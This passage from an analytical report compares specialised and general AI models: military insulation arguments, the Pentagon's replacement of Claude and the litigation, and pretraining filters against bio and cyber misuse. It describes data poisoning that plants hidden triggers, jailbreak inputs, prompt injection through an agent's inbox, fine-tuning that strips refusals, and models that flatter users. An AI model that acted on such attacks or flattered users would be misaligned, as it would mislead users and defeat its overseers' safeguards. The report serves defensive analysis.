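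Developers of general models have also begun to train them on measurements. In 2025 Google and Yale researchers turned records of gene activity into "sentences" that list a cell's genes in order of activity, and trained a general 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on them to produce a specialised one. The specialised model predicted that a certain drug would make some tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise, and experiments on human cells confirmed the effect. An independent laboratory with only public data has little protection against a frontier developer that does the same.

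### Mathematical proof

Mathematics is the clearest case of general models catching up with specialised ones. In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It learned by attempting millions of problems and reinforcing the attempts that Lean accepted. General models were far behind, with OpenAI's GPT-4o solving 13% of the problems in a much easier American qualifying exam.

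The specialist systems needed people to translate the contest problems into Lean by hand, and they took up to three days to produce some solutions, although students have two sessions of four and a half hours. A year later Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model, both general-purpose, each scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the students' time limit. Google had given its model extra training on proofs and a collection of good solutions, so this general model also used specialised methods.

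Specialised provers also reached gold level that summer, among them Aristotle, from the American company Harmonic. In January 2026 Aristotle and GPT-5.2, a general model, settled one of the problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5.2 supplied much of the argument and Aristotle produced the checked Lean proof. During 2026 general models went on to prove major conjectures that had been open for decades.

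AlphaProof's lead came from a training signal that was always right, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. But Lean is free, so every frontier developer could use the same signal, and with far more computing power. Competitors cannot, however, download SteuerLLM's private questions or Thomson Reuters' databases.

### When a specialist wins

Specialists' lead is most secure where their output takes a form that general models do not produce. GraphCast's weather grids are the best example. Legal tools that edit contracts inside Word in the format lawyers expect have a weaker version of this advantage, because developers of general models can add that format too. Anthropic already sells a version of Claude for Word.

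The next best protection is material that the general model has not seen, provided that the owner does not give it to that model along with the question. Bridgewater's investors had judgements that nobody had written down, so no competitor could search for them. Thomson Reuters' advantage lies in documents that a search tool can deliver to any model, and it lasts as long as the company refuses to let frontier models search them or charges enough for access.

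A narrow task helps because a small amount of training can cover most of it. LaborLawLLM and the small models that sort patients' requests both had this advantage, while PsyLLM came out ahead on a single skill but behind over a whole session. The owner has to check that the work is narrow. A labour lawyer's client may also ask about tax, immigration or a pension, and a model that knows only labour law is then worse than a general one.

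Hardware costs can justify choosing a specialist model that scores lower. At half a byte per parameter, SteuerLLM takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on one graphics chip, while DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 336 gigabytes and needs at least five H100s. An office that must process German tax documents on its own machines and can afford only one chip cannot run DeepSeek-R1, even though it scores 11 points higher. The office should still compare SteuerLLM with the best general model that fits on that chip today.

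Many of the remaining wins were against weak models. SteuerLLM beat GPT-4o-mini and LaborLawLLM beat GPT-4o, but neither was tested against a frontier model of its own date. Such a win shows that specialised training improved a particular model, which is useful to know before repeating the training on a newer base model. A buyer deciding whether to use the specialist model needs to compare its score with those of current frontier models given the same documents and tools.

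## Separate models for military and classified work

Armed forces may want their own model even if it scores below frontier models, because a general model could expose secrets, contain hidden faults or come with conditions set by its supplier. On these grounds, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that states may have to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, their term for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. Khlaaf and West wrote the paper at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and Whittaker is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

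### The argument for insulation

They write about what armed forces call ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). They argue that governments have focused on whether AI could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon and have neglected the systems that already help choose targets.

The argument starts with the personal data in training sets. Developers train on web pages, and sometimes on data bought from brokers, and both contain facts about where people live, work and go. Companies gathered much of this to target advertisements, but an army can use the same facts to find and follow someone. Anyone who buys access to the model, even without the weights, can try to test whether a particular record was in the training set or get the model to reproduce passages of its training text. Deleting a record afterwards can make matters worse, because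 the change in the model may reveal what the developer removed. The United States restricted sales of bulk personal data to hostile countries in 2024, but Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the order does not cover models trained on such data.

The paper's examples support this part of the argument only weakly. Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, the Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, depend on personal data but are not foundation models, as the paper acknowledges. In another example, someone connected smart glasses to a face recognition service, and a language model inferred strangers' names and jobs from the web pages the service found. Removing personal data from the language model's training set would not have prevented that. A separate military model would not help either, since an adversary could still use the commercial one. The personal-data argument is therefore a better reason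 to restrict what commercial developers train on than to build military models.

The second danger is that an adversary can attack the model by planting malicious text on web pages that developers are likely to collect, or by influencing the workers who grade the model's answers. The adversary can also write inputs that make the finished model ignore its restrictions. These inputs often work on several models, so an adversary can practise on a public model before attacking a military system built from it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that an attacker could bypass any fine-tuning or safeguard that the military adds.

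This matters more because armed forces cannot trace how a commercial model came about. Safety-critical engineering requires every component of a system to be documented from its source onwards. An aircraft manufacturer can find out which factory made a faulty bolt, but the buyer of a commercial model usually cannot find out which web pages it learned from or who graded its answers. In July 2026, American government lawyers told a court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Defense Department cannot evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). They were defending the exclusion of Anthropic, but the description fits its competitors' models equally well.

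The paper's last argument is that narrow models built for one military purpose do that job better, because neural networks fail on tasks unlike their training data. Scientific models trained on measurements, such as GraphCast, support this for sensor data, and a model that classifies sonar recordings would have the same advantage. Reading intelligence reports is more like the medical and legal work on which general models have beaten most specialised ones.

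Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that governments should assess whether military-only models can be built without commercial sources, and whether they would be more accurate and protect intelligence better. They concede that such models would still make mistakes and leak data to anyone who could observe their outputs. A closed network reduces the leaks because an adversary has to get into it before querying the model, but it doesn't protect against malicious text that the model learned before it was installed.

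### Four degrees of separation

A "separate" model can therefore mean several arrangements, which protect different things. The simplest is to install a commercial model on a closed network, which keeps questions and answers off the vendor's public service. A vendor can also supply a government version of its model with different security controls, features or restrictions. In both cases, the vendor trains the next version and sets the terms of use.

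An armed force that tunes an open-weight model in-house has its own copy of the weights, which no supplier can withdraw. But it still knows little about the base model's training data, and an adversary can download the same base model to look for weaknesses. Only a model trained entirely on data whose origin the owner has checked fully meets the demand for traceability.

| Arrangement | User data | Weights | Vendor control | Training data | Ability given up |
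|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on a closed network | Kept off the public service | Same as the public model, or close to it | Remains, through updates and contract terms | Not separate | Little in the model itself, but connected tools and prompt updates |
| Vendor's government version | Kept off the public service | Partly different, and the vendor keeps a copy | Remains | Mostly not separate | The same, plus any features the vendor has yet to add |
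| Open-weight model tuned in-house | Stays with the owner | Owner holds them, but anyone can download the base | Ends for the copy in hand, not for future bases | Only the tuning data is separate | Several months of frontier progress, more in cyber security and science |
| Model trained only on controlled data | Stays with the owner | Held by the owner alone | None | Separate | Much general knowledge and reasoning |

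The Pentagon could afford to pretrain a large model, since the chips for a run of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, but finding enough checked text would be harder. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, needs 3.75 trillion different ones even if it passes through the same text four times. That is about 765 times what Bloomberg's journalists and analysts contributed to BloombergGPT. To come close, a military developer would have to add general web text, and would then face the poisoning problem again. Alexandra Souly and colleagues showed in 2025 that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed hardly changed with the size of the model or its training set.

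For this reason, training on controlled data suits narrow sensor tasks, where a navy or air force makes its own recordings. For language tasks, the realistic choice is between a vendor's model and an open-weight one.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon had to replace Anthropic's Claude, its main AI model on classified networks. Palantir, a data analysis contractor, had integrated Claude in 2024 into its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to sort intelligence and identify targets. Futurism's *Killer Claude* cites press reports that Maven produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked them by importance. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense who led the replacement, called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model".

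Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that officials were pressing four leading laboratories to accept such terms.

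The raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3 made the dispute worse. Michael said that Anthropic staff called Palantir afterwards to ask whether the military had used their models, and that the call alarmed the Pentagon's leaders because they had no other supplier. He feared that the company might shut off its software during an operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

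Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced on social media that the company was a supply-chain risk and had six months to hand over its services. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

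OpenAI signed a contract for the classified networks within hours of the February announcement. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after its chief executive came under pressure. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, said the contract also limits access to the cloud, so that nobody can build the models directly into weapons or sensors. The Pentagon had replaced one vendor's conditions with another's, although OpenAI's did not cause the same break.

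Replacing the software took longer than signing the contract. Days after Trump's order, American forces were still using Maven with Claude in their offensive against Iran. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that Gemini and ChatGPT were then available only on unclassified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, but sources doubted that it was an equal substitute.

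On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that work had begun on several language models for government-owned environments. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) adds that he expected it to take more than a month just to start moving off Claude. "Government-owned" described the environments, not necessarily the models, and the deals that followed were with vendors. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists seven companies that signed agreements for the classified networks on May 1: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's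 Claude* (2026).

For unclassified work, the department runs GenAI.mil, a portal for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and officials said other models would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok arrived almost nine months later, on August 31. The department cleared both for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil, the vendor's government version of ChatGPT, as a familiar commercial product adapted to military needs such as planning, logistics and administration.

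Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that Maven had moved months earlier. He said the work was going to other frontier vendors and named ChatGPT and Grok on Maven (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The move had taken a little over seven months, about a month longer than planned. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, blames the delay on the number of systems that contained Claude.

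No official has named a replacement that the government trained itself. Nvidia and Reflection publish weights, so their agreements would allow the department to tune an open-weight model in-house, but the public accounts of the migration do not mention such a model. When the department gave up its main supplier, it chose other commercial models, although its budget is far larger than that of any national AI programme.

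### The lawsuits

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She struck down the designation made under the narrower procurement law and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and the order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic. She called the record behind the measures "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

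The other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

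The law covers the risk that somebody might manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the manipulation need not be malicious. Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A ministry could escape a vendor's control by keeping an old copy of the model, but it would fall further behind the frontier with each release. If it wants the newer models, it has to accept whatever the vendor has trained into them.

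Every commercial developer retrains its models, so the same reasoning could apply to any developer that also restricts their use. Judge Karen Henderson warned of this in her dissent, arguing that the law targets sabotage and deception, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms, and that Anthropic's successor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On Anthropic's free-speech claim, the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

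On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would probably agree to, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive. For now the 2018-law designation stands, and Claude remains excluded from the department's systems, including those its contractors run. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon has already moved its work elsewhere, so a victory for Anthropic would not by itself bring Claude back.

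### Developers who build for the military

While the Pentagon was replacing one general model with others, several start-ups argued that it should buy military-specific systems instead. Everyone who makes this case in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* sells such systems or invests in companies that do.

Smack Technologies raised $32 million to build what it calls a "frontier lab for national security". Its co-founder Andrew Markoff, a former Marine special operator, says that models like Claude cannot plan a large raid, in which aircraft, sensors and munitions from different bases must act in a sequence timed to the second. He argues that such planning requires calculations about time, distance and physics and a way to weigh competing goals. He says that "there is no training set for World War Three" and that military manuals do not contain the knowledge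 of experienced operators.

Bridgewater successfully trained a model on its investors' unwritten judgements, which makes the second claim plausible. Smack would similarly need officers who will judge many plans and a reliable way to score the result. Simulated battles could supply scores, but their accuracy would depend on how accurately the simulator represents an enemy nobody has yet fought. Markoff's claim about planning is weaker, because a general model can call a separate scheduling program, just as the models in Stanford's Virtual Lab called AlphaFold. Smack has not published a test of its system against a frontier model that can use a scheduling program.

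Jason Rathje, a former Air Force acquisitions officer who runs the public-sector division of the company webAI, says military customers want control over the model, the data and the machines. He recommends systems tuned for particular jobs such as maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis. The US Army announced its own effort, Project Aria, during the dispute with Anthropic. The project is meant to help the Army develop models and tools for soldiers' operational problems, but the announcement did not include any models to test.

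Pete Walker, a retired Navy commander at the defence company IntelliGenesis, objects that large general models tend to tell users what they want to hear. His company is working on models that challenge users to consider what would follow if their assumptions were false. This would be useful to an intelligence analyst, but models outside the frontier flatter users too, so a military developer that starts from an open-weight model will probably have to train the same tendency out of it.

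Sherman Williams, a Navy veteran whose firm AIN Ventures invests in defence start-ups, makes the strongest case for separate models. He concedes that no start-up will beat the large laboratories on reasoning benchmarks, but argues that a model 85% as capable that runs on a disrupted network is more useful to troops than GPT-5 in a data centre they cannot reach. He adds that data centres are themselves targets, as Iran showed when it targeted an Amazon facility in Bahrain.

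Williams does not say how he measures 85%, but the claim can be worked through if usefulness is proportional to ability and an unreachable model is worth nothing. A remote frontier model that troops can reach a share *a* of the time then has an average usefulness of *a*, and a local model with ability *c* always has usefulness *c*. If troops have both and use the remote one whenever they can, the average is

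a + (1 − a) × c

The table gives this average on a scale where a frontier model that is always available scores 100. It includes a weaker local model, at 55%, for comparison.

| Time connected | Remote only | Local only, 85% | Both, local 85% | Local only, 55% | Both, local 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 85 | 99 | 55 | 98 |
| 85% | 85 | 85 | 98 | 55 | 93 |
| 60% | 60 | 85 | 94 | 55 | 82 |
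| 20% | 20 | 85 | 88 | 55 | 64 |

Williams is right that the local model is better when the connection fails often enough, which for a local model at 85% means more than 15% of the time. His case may be stronger than these averages suggest, since an enemy will try to cut the connection when troops need help most. But having both models is better than having either one in every row, so his argument supports keeping a local model as a fallback while still using the frontier model.

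85% also looks high for a model that has to fit in a vehicle. On the October 2026 Artificial Analysis index, the best models whose weights anyone could then download had 55% of the leader's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, had 79%, but it is Chinese. Index scores are also not proportional to usefulness, and a map-reading or translation task may need much less capability than frontier models offer.

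Closed models such as OpenAI's reach the Pentagon only through the cloud, so frontier models mostly don't compete in places without a connection. There, a start-up's tuned model competes with the untuned open-weight model that fits on the same machine. Williams describes the start-ups' work as adapting open models and making them usable in classified settings.

### What separation costs

The Pentagon's purchases show how much it values the general models' lead. Michael argued for several suppliers because the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week, and he worried about being tied to one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". On May 1, while the department was excluding Anthropic, he said the company was still a supply-chain risk but called Mythos, its best model, "a separate national security moment".

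Having several suppliers protects the department from a dispute with any one of them, but each new model takes months to install on a closed network. Vendors may release several newer versions in that time, so isolation causes a lag even when the military uses the same models as everybody else. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He led the replacement, so he had reason to praise it, and comparing newer versions of one model with an outgoing competitor is not a controlled test. Still, his account suggests that users care more about updates than about which company supplies the model.

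Network restrictions can slow staff down more than an older model does. One anonymous official told Vincent that work which took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. This is a single estimate, and it probably describes the tasks that AI does best. The official blamed missing connections to other software more than the models' abilities. GenAI.mil offered no programming interface, so staff could not build agents with it, and it could not work inside their inboxes.

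Unlike the lag of an open-weight model, that loss is not an unavoidable result of separation, because the department could build the missing connections inside its own network. But each connection that makes an isolated model more productive also gives attackers another way to reach it. An agent that reads a soldier's inbox, for example, could read a message from an outsider containing instructions written to mislead it.

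## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of general models

Armed forces isolate a model to protect their own secrets. Developers of general models worry about misuse, because they offer one model to everybody and some of what it could learn would help a user make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. They can train the general model without the hazardous material and provide the hazardous capabilities only to vetted users, through a separate model.

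The more common safeguard is to train on nearly everything and then fine-tune the model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's parameters. Users sometimes get past the refusals with an unusual prompt, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a few hundred steps of further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without the dangerous material would be harder to misuse.

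### Filtering the training text

The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text each. For some of the models, it filtered the text to remove published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but close to what a weapon maker would need to know.

The team filtered the training text in two stages. First, a language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their typical terms, and software searched all the training text for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the total, stayed in without further checks. The rest went to a classifier that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish, for example, a virology paper from a hospital hygiene leaflet that mentions pathogens. The whole process took a day and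 a half on 80 H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training itself.

The team made the strictest version by skipping the classifier and dropping every document the word search had flagged. For a milder version, the team used the classifier in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where it let nearly half of the flagged documents back in.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with expert-written multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss on tests of everyday reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered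 area.

These were weak models, even for their size. A frontier model might infer some of the missing facts from general biology, so the same filter could be less effective.

Dropping a whole document because of one paragraph also wastes the rest of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed only the relevant tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. This weakened medical ability as much as dropping documents did, and did less harm to other abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

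### How long the removal lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid the safeguards added after training in the others. Anyone who adapts an open-weight model, such as a hospital that tunes one on its discharge letters, could therefore remove such safeguards by accident.

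Resisting 10,000 steps is still a modest achievement, because the attack took 17 hours on two chips, or about $70 at the price used earlier, and an attacker who can run a hundred steps can usually run many thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good text would be harder to get than chips. The public dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop an amateur, but it probably wouldn't stop a state with its own biologists.

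The filtered models also answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes such passages prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Teaching the models false biology did not help and often raised their scores on the hazard test.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of the protein model ESM3, excluded a large set of viral proteins. James Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on viral sequences restored part of Evo 2's missing ability, so the protection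 is weaker than the gap in its training data suggests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI applied the idea to a near-frontier model in October 2026. Its Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning on graded tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got steadily better at breaking into software as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the graded tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

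Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program while the program's normal protections are on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the DeepSeek score, which is also from Moonshot's test.

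| Model | Tasks solved, % |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 |

The later training added 57 points, and the removal took back 9.5 of them, or one sixth. Percentage points understate the effect near the top of the scale, where there is little room left to improve. The removal doubled the share of failed tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. On the logarithmic scale that item response theory uses, it took back about 27% of the gain. On both scales, most of the new hacking ability came from training that had nothing to do with security.

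Breaking into a program takes much the same skills as repairing one. Both require reading unfamiliar code, guessing where the flaw is, testing the guess and persisting through many failures. Every programming task uses these skills, so Moonshot could not have removed them without making the model much worse for programmers.

K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so the removal did not affect the pretraining data. A filter applied from the start, like O'Brien's, might have removed more of the dangerous knowledge. But K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks, so pretraining alone cannot explain the released model's score.

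K3 complicates the idea that hacking ability develops automatically with general ability. In July, the British and American testing institutes assessed it on a benchmark that, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a model a known flaw and asks for a complete working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did far worse on such attacks than the leading American models, and connects this with an allegation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable. A model trained on the outputs of one that declines security work would see few examples of it. Whether or not the allegation is true, K3.1 Pro made up most of the shortfall with hardly any security examples of its own, so a lack of such examples seems to have delayed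 the ability without preventing it.

Independent tests gave similar results. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three simulated company networks with stronger defences than those AISI had used before, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that aim because it is level with a closed model from June, but it is also the first open-weight model to reach that level.

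### Versions for vetted users

Developers already offer stronger or less restricted versions to selected customers. Claude Mythos Preview set the pattern in April 2026. ORF Middle East reports that OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted security staff, while putting stricter automatic safeguards on the public GPT-5.5.

| Version | Who gets it | Difference from the general or public version |
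|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations vetted by Anthropic | Sister version of the public Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards |
| OpenAI models under Trusted Access for Cyber | Vetted security staff | Same model, with fewer automatic blocks |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security staff | GPT-5.4, fine-tuned to refuse less security work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | OpenAI model tuned for biology and drug research |
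| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Users of its developer's online service | Far larger than ESM3-open, without that version's data exclusions |

Most of these are the general model with different permissions, sometimes after some fine-tuning. Only the two ESM3 versions differ in their training data. Permissions are easy to change, and the restricted version never lags, because each new general model comes with one. But the public model also has the hazardous ability, behind safeguards that may fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates what such safeguards hold back. With them switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help, even though its designers had planted no way in.

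Developers can also build a separate security model by using a filter to select security text instead of removing it. *RedSage* (2026) describes a small model built this way, with an approach much like Fraunhofer's in medicine. Its developers continued an existing model's pretraining on 11.7 billion tokens of security text that a classifier had picked from the web, plus 0.7 billion from trusted sources. Microsoft also has a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. But if hacking ability comes mostly from general programming skill, a small security model will tend to trail a large general model with its safeguards off, however much security text it is trained on.

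In biology a real separation is more plausible, but a developer that has filtered its general model still has to give vetted users the missing knowledge. Training it back in would be hard for the same reason it is hard for attackers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the hazardous documents in a separate library that the general model can search only when a trusted user is asking. Filtered models can still use passages supplied to them, which is a weakness in a downloadable model but useful when the developer controls the library. Like any retrieval index, the library would also work with the next general model.

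In 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Anthropic described another method, in which hazardous text changes only a designated set of parameters during pretraining. The developer can later delete those parameters, so one training run could yield both a public model without them and a restricted model that keeps them. The team tried the method on models with a few hundred million parameters, so nobody knows yet how it would work at frontier scale.

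### Which abilities can be separated

Filtering works best on facts that few documents contain and that a reader could not easily work out, such as details about a particular pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this knowledge with tendencies like using abusive language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Two teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes more vulnerable to manipulative prompts than models trained on it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to abuse to recognise it.

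Hacking is a skill rather than a fact or a tendency, and ordinary work also trains that skill. Persuasion and planning are probably similar. In biology, someone trying to make a pathogen would need both rare facts and practical help with failed experiments, and a model could learn to give that help from harmless laboratory work. Removing the facts could therefore leave much of the practical help in place.

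Filtering may also become less effective as models improve. Better reasoning lets a model work out more of what its training data left out, and an agent with web access can look up anything public. Filtering would then mainly keep out knowledge that is hard to find or collect.

### What defenders and researchers lose

Curbing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability limits attackers, but it equally limits companies that run the model on their own machines to look for holes in their software. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open models help organisations inspect old systems that nobody else examines. The article also describes draft Chinese export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws, though defenders use those tools too.

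Restricted versions put anyone who fails the vetting at a disadvantage. Mythos found flaws in the OpenBSD operating system that had survived 27 years of expert testing, and a bank without access could not search its own systems in the same way. European authorities disagreed about the remedy. Germany's central bank publicly called for European access, while the Swiss financial regulator warned that uncontrolled, broad availability would itself be a systemic risk.

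In biology, the excluded material includes the viruses that vaccine and antiviral researchers study. Evo 2 would be of little use to these researchers for studying those viruses unless they retrained it, which takes chips and engineers that many laboratories lack.

Vetting also protects for only a limited time. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on June 9, and on November 4 Moonshot published the weights of a model that did about as well on AISI's three networks. Partners with access from the start had nearly five months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable tool. ENISA, which got access on September 10, had less than eight weeks.
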